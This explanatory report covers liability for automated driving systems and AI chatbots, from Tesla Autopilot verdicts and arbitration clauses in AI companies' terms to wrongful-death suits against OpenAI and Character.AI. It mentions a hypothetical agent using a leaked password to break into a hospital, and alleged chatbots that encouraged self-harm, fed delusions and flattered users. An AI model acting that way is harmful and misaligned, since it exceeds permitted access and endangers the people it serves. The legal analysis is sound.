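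People can also blame the machine by mistake. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, the driver said the car had been on Autopilot, and the woman's family sued both the driver and Tesla (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

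### Drivers who agreed to pay attention

Tesla's usual defence is that its drivers knew they had to stay alert. Before using the steering feature for the first time, a driver has to accept an on-screen message that says the car is not autonomous. A shorter reminder appears each time the driver turns the feature on. These messages don't waive the driver's right to sue, but they give Tesla evidence that it warned the driver and that the driver was careless.

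The defence worked in the first trial, in Los Angeles in April 2023. Justine Hsu's Model S had swerved into the central divider of a city street and injured her face. Tesla argued that the manual told drivers not to use Autopilot on city streets and that Hsu's hands were off the wheel. A safety campaigner quoted in *Driver who claimed Tesla's Autopilot caused a crash* (Nayak and Schneider, 2023) objected that Tesla had the technology to prevent such use and chose not to. The jury found for Tesla, and jurors said afterwards that they blamed driver distraction.

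Tesla won again that October in a Riverside, California, case over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 had left a highway at 65 miles per hour and hit a palm tree. The crash also badly injured two passengers, whose lawyers asked for $400 million plus punitive damages. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. The jury voted 9–3 for Tesla, but Carrier Management (2023) notes that the jury had to decide only whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering. It did not consider the stronger argument in most Autopilot suits, that the design leads drivers to stop paying attention.

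### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot along an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour, above Autopilot's limit of 45 on such roads. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

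Much of the evidence favoured Tesla. McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and he later agreed that watching the road was his job. The claimants' own experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot. But the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) also lists facts that were awkward for the company:

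- The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but sounded no alarm and did not brake.
- Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on this one.
- In three months of ownership, McGee had set off 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He would often pull over, put the car in park, and then carry on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this and did little about it.

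In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the claimants' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

McGee's promise to stay attentive could not bind two strangers at the roadside, but it still helped Tesla, because Florida makes each defendant pay only its own share of the compensation. Even in Tesla's worst defeat, the other two-thirds, about $86 million, fell on McGee, who is unlikely to have that kind of money. A driver hurt in a similar crash today, and as much to blame as McGee, might get nothing from Tesla, because for claims arising since 2023 Florida has barred people from recovering compensation if they are more than half to blame for their own harm.

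Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). In October 2025, Bloom had sanctioned Tesla for deliberate violations concerning crash data. Tesla had told the claimants that the data did not exist, and an independent researcher then recovered it.

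Tesla's appeal was still pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a supporting brief with an insurers' association, a technology group and the American Tort Reform Association, which tobacco companies had once helped to fund. They asked the appeals court to reject any duty to fit features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the judgment reversed or the punitive damages cut to three times the "net" compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The word "net" matters because three times Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation is $129 million, which would reduce the total bill from $243 million to about $172 million. Three times the full $129 million in compensation would be $387 million, and the punitive award is already below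 that.

### Did Tesla pick its cases?

| Case | Who was hurt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu | Driver | Tesla won at trial, April 2023 |
| Lee | Driver and passengers | Tesla won at trial, October 2023 |
| Huang | Driver | Settled the day before trial, April 2024 |
| Banner | Driver | Tesla won an appeal on punitive damages, February 2025; settled that July |
| Benavides | Two bystanders | Tesla lost at trial, August 2025; appeal pending |
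| Story | Pedestrian | Settled in 2026 |
| Mendoza | Driver and passenger | Settled in September 2026 |

In *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, Lambert (2026) sees a pattern of Tesla settling fatal cases just before a jury hears them, and adds that the company lost badly the one time it didn't settle. The second claim overlooks the Lee trial, which Tesla won.

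Some of the record looks like selective settlement. Tesla went to trial against a driver who had ignored the manual and another who had been drinking. It settled with the Mendoza family after a judge ruled that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" and that the family could sue over some of Elon Musk's public claims about it.

The clearest case is that of Jeremy Banner, who died when his Model 3 drove under a truck that was crossing the highway. A trial judge allowed his estate to seek punitive damages, and Tesla appealed before trial. In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, Kuntz (2025) wrote for a Florida appeals court that punitive damages required recklessness comparable to manslaughter. The court thought Tesla's conduct fell far short of that because the company had warned drivers repeatedly and met industry and regulatory standards. Five months later Tesla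 paid to settle with Banner's widow and avoid a trial, but it could still cite the published ruling in other Florida cases.

Benavides seems at first to fit the theory less well. Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). Leaving aside legal costs and later cases, risking $243 million to avoid paying $60 million makes sense only if the chance of losing is below about 25%. But Tesla may have thought the Banner ruling made punitive damages unlikely. Without them, the verdict would have cost Tesla $43 million, less than the settlement offer. McGee's admissions may also have made the case seem worth fighting.

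There are more ordinary explanations for the settlements. A jury's verdict sets no precedent, so a company that settles the night before a trial is probably more worried about the size of the award, the publicity, or internal documents that other claimants could use. Electrek's *Tesla settles another wrongful death lawsuit, but not about Autopilot this time* (2026) reports that Tesla also settled a suit unrelated to Autopilot just as jury selection was due to begin. In Walter Huang's case, investigators thought he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone, which should have helped the defence. Nobody outside Tesla can rule these explanations out, because there are only seven cases and the settlement terms are secret. The Banner appeal is better evidence of playing for rules than the settlements are.

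### Who counts as the driver?

Legislatures can decide who is to blame before a court does. Several American states have laws on who counts as the driver when a fully automated system is in control. Florida treats the system itself as the operator, while a 2017 Texas law named the system's owner. These provisions mostly concern traffic offences. Software has no money to compensate an injured person, and the provisions don't settle who must.

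Michigan went further in 2016 and made carmakers that run automated taxi fleets assume liability when the system is at fault. General Motors had lobbied for the law, which also favoured established carmakers over technology companies such as Google. Accepting liability may have been worth it to keep rivals out.

The most ambitious proposal on driver assistance was a Florida bill by state senator Tom Leek. *An act relating to liability of advanced driving system manufacturers and developers* (Leek, 2026) would have barred nearly all claims over the design, warnings or performance of such systems. A claimant could have overcome the bar only with clear and convincing evidence of a known manufacturing defect in the hardware, a breach of a federal standard for driving systems, use outside the conditions the system was designed for, or fraud or concealment.

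The bill excluded Level 2 systems from the third exception, which would otherwise seem to cover McGee's crash, since it happened on a road where the manual said not to use the steering feature. The Benavides complaint alleged defective design, inadequate warnings, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Under the bill, none of these claims could have succeeded without proof of a known manufacturing defect in the hardware, a breach of a federal standard, or fraud or concealment. The bill died in committee in March 2026. State records show that a lobbying firm had recently begun working for Tesla on liability for driver assistance, but they don't show that Tesla wrote or requested the bill.

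Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for how a self-driving car drives from the person in the driving seat to a company, normally the manufacturer or software developer. A car can count as self-driving only if the government authorises it, and it must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when the car gives proper notice. The Act also restricts marketing that could make drivers think an unauthorised car drives itself. British carmakers had pressed for legislation because they could not sell self-driving cars without it. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

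Under an earlier British law, passed in 2018, the insurer pays anyone injured while a car is driving itself and can then recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective. The carmaker then has to argue about defects with an insurer, which also deals with such disputes regularly. The scheme would not cover Autopilot as McGee used it, because a British court would treat him as the driver. His insurer would still have had to pay the victims in full, since compulsory motor insurance in Britain has no upper limit for injuries.

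Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026) describes a US House bill, H.R. 4661, that would allow more driverless vehicles and override state laws requiring a human driver in commercial ones. The autonomous vehicle industry, which has long wanted one set of national rules, was increasing its lobbying, and executives from Waymo, Tesla and the industry's trade association were due to testify at a Senate hearing. Overriding a requirement for a human driver would not by itself block injury suits. An earlier self-driving bill, which passed the House in 2017 but never became law, expressly preserved those suits, although Honda's airbag case showed that such a clause does not always save a claim.

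### Taxis with nobody at the wheel

A driverless taxi has no user who promised to watch the road. The company usually owns the car and runs the service as well as developing the software, so an injured pedestrian has an obvious defendant. (Riders may have accepted an arbitration clause, but pedestrians have not.)

This also changes what the company gains from safety. Suppose a design change costs $600,000 and removes a 1% chance of a crash that causes $129 million in losses. The expected loss is $1.29 million, so the change is worth making, and a taxi company that bears the whole loss will make it. A carmaker that expects a jury to put two-thirds of the fault on the driver saves only about $430,000, so it will leave the change out unless it also fears punitive damages or bad publicity.

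Taxi companies can still blame other road users. Google reported that human drivers had caused all but one of its test cars' accidents between 2015 and 2017. Elish notes that a surprising number were rear-end collisions, and suggests that the cars may have driven so cautiously that people misjudged what they would do. Blame was easier to divide after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver knocked a woman into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise could blame the other driver for the first impact but not for the dragging.

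AI agents can act with or without human approval, and the developer decides how often they have to ask for it. In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers confirm each automatic lane change with the turn signal, which would have made the driver responsible for a manoeuvre the car had chosen. An agent that asked the flower shop's employee before using the leaked hospital password would be safer, but it would also leave a record of the employee clicking "approve". The developer could show that record to a jury even if the employee had approved 50 other requests that morning and stopped reading them. AI companies already blame users for misuse in some of the chatbot cases.

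## What do arbitration clauses and terms of use do to claims?

A developer can more easily blame a user who has already accepted responsibility in writing. Anyone who opens an account with an AI developer agrees to its terms of use, and few people read them. The terms can determine who decides a dispute, how much the user can recover and who pays if the software harms somebody else.

### Suing alone for $30.22

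An arbitration clause sends disputes to an arbitrator, usually a lawyer or retired judge, instead of a court. The arbitrator hears the case in private and makes a binding decision. A court can set the decision aside for corruption and a few other serious faults, but generally not for getting the law wrong. Most consumer clauses include a class-action waiver, which makes each customer bring a separate claim instead of joining a single suit for everyone affected.

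The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements, except on grounds that would defeat any contract, such as fraud. It was unclear whether the Act protected class waivers, which bar customers from bringing class actions, until the US Supreme Court decided *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Vincent and Liza Concepcion had sued AT&T for charging them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. California's courts refused to enforce class waivers in many small consumer disputes, because hardly anyone would bring such a claim alone. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Act overrode California's rule. The majority relied on obstacle preemption, the doctrine that had blocked the claim against Honda in the airbag case. It reasoned that class proceedings would make arbitration slower, more formal and riskier for companies, which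 would defeat the Act's purpose.

AT&T's clause was fairly generous. The company paid the arbitration fees for any claim that wasn't frivolous, and promised at least $7,500 to a customer who won more than AT&T's last settlement offer. The Concepcions might have done better in individual arbitration than in a class action. But Justice Breyer asked in dissent what rational lawyer would have represented them for the possible fees from a $30.22 claim.

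In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Court upheld class waivers in employment contracts, again by five votes to four. It rejected the workers' argument that labour law protected their right to sue together. Anyone who applies for a job at OpenAI now agrees to individual arbitration by doing so. Congress can make exceptions, and since 2022 a federal statute has let people with sexual harassment or assault claims go to court despite an arbitration clause.

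### Claims that leave no trace

Very few people arbitrate over small sums. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Arbitration Study* (2015) covered six markets, including credit cards and payday loans, and found only about 25 consumer arbitration claims a year for $1,000 or less. Defenders of arbitration fairly point out that most people with small claims would never have sued anyway and that class actions often pay each member very little. But a class action can still make a company pay for a small loss it has caused to each of a million people.

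A privacy suit against OpenAI shows how much money a class-action waiver can save a company. In May 2026, a ChatGPT user filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI let outsiders collect what people typed. The law firm FKKS notes that the user expects millions of class members and that damages would be $5,000 per violation. For a million people with one violation each, damages would come to $5 billion. If the waiver holds and one in a thousand of them brings a claim alone, the total would fall to $5 million.

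Arbitration also keeps evidence out of public view. It has no open hearing or public court file, and the parties usually exchange fewer documents than in a lawsuit. Researchers got access to the tobacco companies' papers because of litigation in open court. If smokers had agreed to arbitrate when they bought their cigarettes, many of those papers might still be secret.

Finally, an arbitrator's decision sets no precedent. In the family leave cases that Albiston studied, judges published their reasons when they threw out a worker's claim, so employers built up a record of rulings in their favour. Arbitration produces no such record for either side, so it suits a developer that wants to avoid rulings altogether but not one that wants favourable rulings. If adult users have to arbitrate, courts will make the law mostly in cases brought by children, bereaved families and bystanders, which may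 be the hardest cases for a developer to win.

### What AI companies ask users to accept

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require American consumers to arbitrate any claim relating to its services, even one that arose before the terms existed. A user can opt out within 30 days of opening an account. This option poses little risk to the company, because hardly anyone plans a lawsuit when they sign up, and courts are more willing to enforce a clause that people could have refused. Either side can still go to court over intellectual property or to stop unauthorised use of the service, which are the disputes a developer is most likely to start.

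Businesses sign a separate agreement. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to online terms, reports that OpenAI's current version dates from January 2026 and also requires arbitration.

Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, has a similar clause. According to Terms.Law, users first have to send a notice by certified mail and negotiate for 60 days, and they can opt out by email within 30 days.

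Not every company requires consumers to arbitrate. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have no arbitration clause or class waiver and send disputes to the courts in San Francisco, but its *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers to arbitrate. Google's general terms of May 2024 also left American consumers free to sue in court. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, consumers can sue in their local courts and face no dollar cap on their claims. OpenAI can evidently sell the same product without mandatory arbitration or a dollar cap where the law gives consumers stronger rights.

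| Terms | Version | Who decides disputes | Most the user can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, US consumers | January 2026 | Arbitrator | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more |
| OpenAI business terms | January 2026 | Arbitrator | 12 months' fees |
| OpenAI, European consumers | As posted in September 2026 | Local court | No fixed sum |
| Anthropic, consumers | October 2025 | San Francisco court | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more |
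| Anthropic, businesses | As posted in November 2026 | Arbitrator | 12 months' fees |

The American terms apply their caps only as far as the law allows, and courts often refuse to apply such limits to serious physical injury. Under the commercial code that nearly every state has adopted, courts presume that a limit on damages for bodily injury from consumer goods is too unfair to enforce, although software may not count as goods. Courts are much more likely to enforce a cap when a business has lost money.

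Both companies also hold users responsible for what agents do. Anthropic's consumer terms cover all "Actions" the model takes on a user's behalf, and forbid using the service to get into a system without permission. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, also require users to give an agent oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". These terms help the developer to blame the user, as Tesla's on-screen reminders do.

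### Do companies win more often in arbitration?

A company that regularly goes to arbitration has an advantage it would not have in court, because it helps choose the person who decides. It can keep track of how each arbitrator ruled in its earlier cases, and arbitrators know that the company may not choose them again if it dislikes their rulings.

The early evidence comes from employment disputes. *Employment Arbitration: The Repeat Player Effect* (Bingham, 1997) examined 270 decisions from 1993 and 1994 by arbitrators working through the American Arbitration Association, a large arbitration provider. Employees won something in 71% of cases against employers that appeared once in the sample, but in only 16% against employers that appeared more than once. Bingham later linked much of this gap to the kind of employee. One-time employers often faced executives who had negotiated their own contracts,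 while repeat employers mostly faced ordinary workers whose staff handbooks required arbitration.

*An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) covers a larger sample of 1,213 decisions from cases filed between 2003 and 2007. Employees won about 32% of cases against one-time employers and 17% against repeat employers. *The Arbitration Epidemic* (Stone and Colvin, 2015) reports that employees had a 17.9% chance of winning the first time an employer appeared before an arbitrator, but only 4.5% after the employer had appeared before the same arbitrator in 25 cases.

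*After the Revolution* (Horton and Chandrasekher, 2015) covers 4,839 consumer claims filed with the same arbitration provider between 2009 and 2013. Again, the companies that arbitrated most did better than the rest. But after the Concepcion ruling, some consumers' lawyers had also become repeat players by filing many separate claims against one company.

None of these results proves that arbitrators favour their regular customers. A large employer may have a good internal complaints system that settles the strong claims, so mostly weak ones reach a hearing. It may also have better lawyers, while many of the workers have none. Win rates in court are also hard to interpret, because they too leave out claims that were settled earlier.

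Egan, Matvos and Seru (2018) came closer to isolating the arbitrator's role in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*. They used roughly 9,000 disputes between investors and brokerage firms, in which a computer draws up a random list of arbitrators and each side strikes out or ranks the names. Because the list is random, its makeup should not depend on the strength of the investor's claim. Firms still tended to get arbitrators who had favoured the industry before, presumably because they knew more about the names than investors did. The researchers estimated that investors would receive $60,000 more on average if neither side had a say in the choice. About 40% of that difference arose because arbitrators compete to be chosen, which tilts the whole pool towards the industry, so even an investor who researched every name could not avoid that part.

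The $60,000 figure depends on an economic model, and investors' claims are larger than most consumers'. Still, the study suggests that weak claims don't explain the whole repeat-player effect. AI developers have probably arbitrated too few injury claims to gain the same knowledge of arbitrators, but they can hire law firms that have it.

### Five thousand claims at once

Companies that banned class actions had assumed that few people would file claims alone. But claimants' lawyers found that they could recruit thousands of people online and file their claims together, which greatly increased the company's share of the arbitration fees. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, as its contract required. At $1,900 a claim, DoorDash faced about $9.5 million in fees before any arbitrator considered whether it owed the couriers anything. Amazon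 dropped its consumer arbitration clause in 2021, after customers filed about 75,000 claims over recordings made by its Alexa speakers.

OpenAI's terms are meant to prevent this. If the same lawyers file 25 or more similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company groups them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. 5,000 claims would then incur 100 sets of fees instead of 5,000. At DoorDash's rate, the bill would fall from $9.5 million to $190,000. Character.AI uses test cases, and the other claims follow later.

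In 2024 a federal appeals court refused to enforce Ticketmaster's version of such rules, partly because the results of a few test cases could bind customers who had taken no part in them. Under OpenAI's terms, if a judge strikes down part of the arbitration clause and the rest would allow a class arbitration, the entire section on disputes no longer applies and the case goes to court. That is a sensible precaution for a company facing a huge claim, because it could appeal a judge's mistake but probably couldn't get an arbitrator's overturned.

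### People who never agreed

A contract normally binds only those who accept it, so a bystander hurt by an AI agent can go to court. But the bystander may well have accepted the developer's terms for some unrelated reason. In 2024, a man sued Disney over his wife's death after a meal at a restaurant in its Florida resort. Disney argued that he had agreed to arbitrate years before, when he signed up for a trial subscription to its streaming service. It dropped the argument after a public outcry.

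Uber had more success that year against a couple who were badly hurt in one of its cars. A New Jersey appeals court sent their claim to arbitration because someone had accepted the company's December 2021 terms on the wife's phone while ordering food. The couple said it was their daughter. Uber now also offers rides in driverless cars in some cities, so the same kind of clause could cover a passenger injured in one.

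OpenAI's consumer clause covers any claim "arising out of or relating to" its services and does not require the claimant to have been the one using them. A developer with such a clause could try Disney's argument on a patient who happened to have a ChatGPT account. The developer would probably struggle, since a federal appeals court refused in 2020 to let the television company DirecTV rely on a clause its customer had signed with AT&T's phone business years before AT&T bought DirecTV.

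Companies sometimes try to use arbitration clauses in contracts they aren't party to. ChatGPT subscribers brought an antitrust suit over OpenAI's cloud computing deal with Microsoft. Microsoft accused them of dodging the arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*). The subscribers replied that Microsoft had no right to force them into arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *ChatGPT Users Say Microsoft Can't Duck Antitrust Suit*).

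Children can usually disown contracts they made while under age, which matters for chatbots because OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission. But disowning a contract can take a long time. A.F. (2025), in *Testimony of A.F.*, told a Senate subcommittee about her suit against Character.AI, which alleges that its chatbots encouraged her autistic son to harm himself. According to A.F., the company argued that a contract he had supposedly accepted at 15 required arbitration and limited its liability to $100, and made clear that the family would be stuck in appeals for years if they refused to arbitrate. When they did start an arbitration to have the contract declared void, she said, the company would not take part.

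A developer can credibly threaten to delay a claim because federal law lets a company appeal immediately if a judge refuses to order arbitration. A claimant who is ordered to arbitrate usually has to do so before appealing. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the trial judge must also pause the case during the company's appeal. Even a developer with a weak argument for arbitration can gain a year or more this way, and that delay is much harder on a family paying for a child's treatment than on a company.

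When a user dies, states disagree about whether the arbitration clause the user accepted also binds relatives who sue over the death but never agreed to it themselves. It does in Texas, which treats the family's claim as depending on the dead person's rights. Pennsylvania treats the claim as the family's own, so a developer could face a jury there over a death that would go to a private arbitrator in Texas.

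### Who pays for the hospital?

Suppose the flower shop had bought the agent that broke into the hospital from its developer for $200 a month, on the terms OpenAI offered businesses from May 2025 until the current version replaced them. The hospital and the patient signed nothing, so they can sue the developer in court. The shop has to take its complaint to an arbitrator and can recover at most a year's fees, or $2,400, unless the developer was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. Even within that limit, the shop normally can't claim lost profits.

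The agreement also contains an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. The shop has to pay for third-party claims related to applications it has built, its "Customer Content" (which includes the model's output), or its use of the service in breach of the agreement. If a jury puts half of the patient's $10 million loss on the developer, the developer could demand that $5 million from the shop. The $2,400 cap does not apply to indemnities. OpenAI's own indemnity is uncapped too, but it covers only intellectual property claims, so it would not help the shop.

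In practice, a flower shop doesn't have $5 million. Courts also tend to want very clear wording before they let a company pass on the cost of its own carelessness. The clause matters more when the deployer is a bank or a large software firm, which could pay but could also negotiate a better contract. Anthropic's narrower business terms make the customer cover claims related to its inputs or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules. The shop could reply that the break-in was not part of its request to deliver flowers.

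An arbitrator would settle that argument in private. The hospital's suit could produce a public ruling on what developers owe to strangers, but other deployers would not learn how the loss was divided afterwards. The indemnity may also reduce safety, because a developer that can pass losses to solvent customers has less reason to pay for precautions.

A developer that cares about precedent might still hesitate to use the customer's indemnity. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, whoever pays for a claim also controls the defence and, within limits, the settlement. If the customer paid, its lawyers would decide whether to settle with the claimant or continue to a ruling that could affect every other developer. By contrast, when an author sues a business customer for copyright infringement over text the model produced, the developer pays, so it chooses which of those cases to settle and which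 to take to judgment.

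## How are AI companies fighting the first injury lawsuits?

Arbitration clauses have not kept AI companies out of court. OpenAI now faces 33 coordinated injury suits in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), along with others in federal court and suits by nine states. No jury appears to have decided a case over a death linked to a chatbot, so the law so far consists mostly of trial judges' rulings on whether a claim can proceed.

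### From one family to nine states

Megan Garcia brought the first American wrongful-death suit against an AI company in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had become intensely attached to a chatbot on Character.AI and died by suicide. Garcia sued the developer, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. In early 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas who had brought similar suits.

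Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Seven more plaintiffs followed in November and asked for a single judge to handle all eight cases. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it (Superior Court of California (2026), in *Order Re*). In February the court grouped 12 cases and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. By July there were about two dozen cases, and the claimants' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

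First County Bank filed one of the 12 as executor for Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman. Adams's son killed her and then himself, and the bank alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions during months of conversations. The son's estate sued separately in federal court, where OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because of the bank's lawsuit. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 and accused OpenAI of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law". He reasoned that ChatGPT might have contributed to one death and not the other. He did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable for either.

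Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that these states' complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public about how safe ChatGPT is.

| Suit | Who was harmed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | User aged 14 | Settled |
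| Raine v. OpenAI | User aged 16 | Part of the San Francisco group |
| First County Bank v. OpenAI | A user's mother | Part of the San Francisco group |
| Lyons v. OpenAI | The son who killed her | Going ahead in federal court |
| Florida State University shooting | People shot by a user | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
| Florida v. OpenAI | The public | Filed in June |
| Eight other states v. OpenAI | The public | Filed in October |

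The range of alleged harms is also growing. The parents of a woman with epilepsy blame ChatGPT's advice about her medicine for her death (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The insurer Nippon Life wants OpenAI to repay what it spent dealing with meritless court filings that someone wrote with ChatGPT's help.

### Is ChatGPT a product?

In its San Francisco filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the judge agrees, the families lose their product liability claims and have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

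That would matter a lot in California, one of the states that apply the consumer-expectations test. A claimant there can also show that the design caused the harm, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. With a service, the families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, mostly from records OpenAI holds.

The judge in Garcia's case treated the Character.AI app as a product because her claims concerned specific design features. Judges in California have disagreed about similar claims against social media companies. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which favours the claimants' view, describes the split. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the judge held that social media platforms are services, partly because nobody can touch them, and compared the product claims to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". Another judge, in a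 case about drug sales over Snapchat, called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims proceed. A federal judge instead examined each feature of the platforms separately.

The families suing OpenAI have adopted this feature-by-feature approach, attacking ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its human-like manner, its tendency to agree with users and the ways it prolongs conversations. SCOCAblog argues that a personalised result does not turn a product into a service, because the company supplies the same software to everyone. That argument is persuasive for a memory feature or a missing age check, but less so for a single reply, which resembles advice to one person.

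An older case helps both sides. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims that two readers had brought against the publisher of a mushroom guide after eating poisonous mushrooms. The court held that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book, but it suggested in passing that faulty software might be different.

The coordination order stopped OpenAI from challenging the pleadings until the coordinating judge took charge, and the question was still undecided at the start of December. A published appeals ruling would settle it for California's trial courts, unless another appeals court in the state disagreed.

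### Whose speech is it?

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred Garcia's suit. Courts have rejected many claims against other media on this ground. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court dismissed a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide.

The company relied on its users' right to receive speech, so it did not have to say who was speaking. The judge agreed that the company could assert this right but was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. The company then asked permission to appeal immediately, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* recounts, but the judge refused.

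FIRE, a free-speech organisation, supported the appeal. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE argues that the judge ignored the developer's own rights. It says that people at the company make expressive decisions when they train and fine-tune a model, so the model transmits their expression. Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law reply that the output lacks the human intention that expression requires.

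Each side has a point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level", why a model chooses certain words. A developer that can't explain a reply will struggle to show that the reply expresses the company's message. But making a model refuse some requests or adopt a warm tone is a deliberate choice. FIRE's argument is therefore strongest for general policies on how a model should talk, which overlap with the design features the families challenge.

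The free-speech defence has come up again in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The widow of a man who died there argues that the First Amendment cannot protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

A developer that adopts its model's words as its own also takes a risk, because people can sue a speaker for false statements. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with his claim against Google that its chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault (Claims Journal, 2026).

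### A shield built for websites

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for content that other people supply. Social media companies have used it to defeat many lawsuits. This defence is harder for an AI developer to make, because its own model composed the reply. The developer could argue that the model only rearranges text from users and the internet, but that would undercut any claim that the output is the company's speech. Defendants may plead inconsistent defences, so a developer could still try both.

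No appeals court seems to have decided whether the statute covers a chatbot's own words. The nearest rulings involve social media companies that use AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes a 2024 decision that the platform X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. But in March 2026, a federal judge in California found in *Bouck v. Meta* that the statute might not cover advertisements that Meta's AI tools had helped produce. If other courts agree, they may treat such output as the platform's own creation (Baran, Kim and Halberstadter). The statute should be less likely to cover a chatbot's reply than those advertisements, since the reply may have no advertiser or other outside author.

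The claimants also respond that they are suing over the chatbot's design. A Massachusetts court accepted this argument in the state's case against Meta, reasoning that the features that allegedly made Instagram addictive were not third-party content (Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*). Focusing on design can therefore help claimants against three defences, by making the chatbot look more like a product, less like a speaker and less like a host for other people's words.

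### Blaming the user

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and argued that he had broken its terms, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also argued that he had bypassed its safety measures and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI designed it to work.

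Breaking the terms is unlikely to defeat the claim by itself. Makers generally have to guard against misuse they can foresee, and a company that forbids a particular use has foreseen it. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) notes that Nippon Life's suit may turn a developer's terms into evidence of when the developer recognised a risk. A jury could still assign Adam part of the fault for breaking the terms, which would reduce his parents' award.

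Causation is probably the companies' strongest defence. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* explains that California law requires the defendant's conduct to have been a "substantial factor" in the harm. It does not have to be the only cause. But courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act that breaks the causal link to someone else's carelessness, and a user may have been ill long before opening an account. Chat logs can help plaintiffs answer these objections because they show what the user said before and after each reply, but they can also show that the user ignored warnings.

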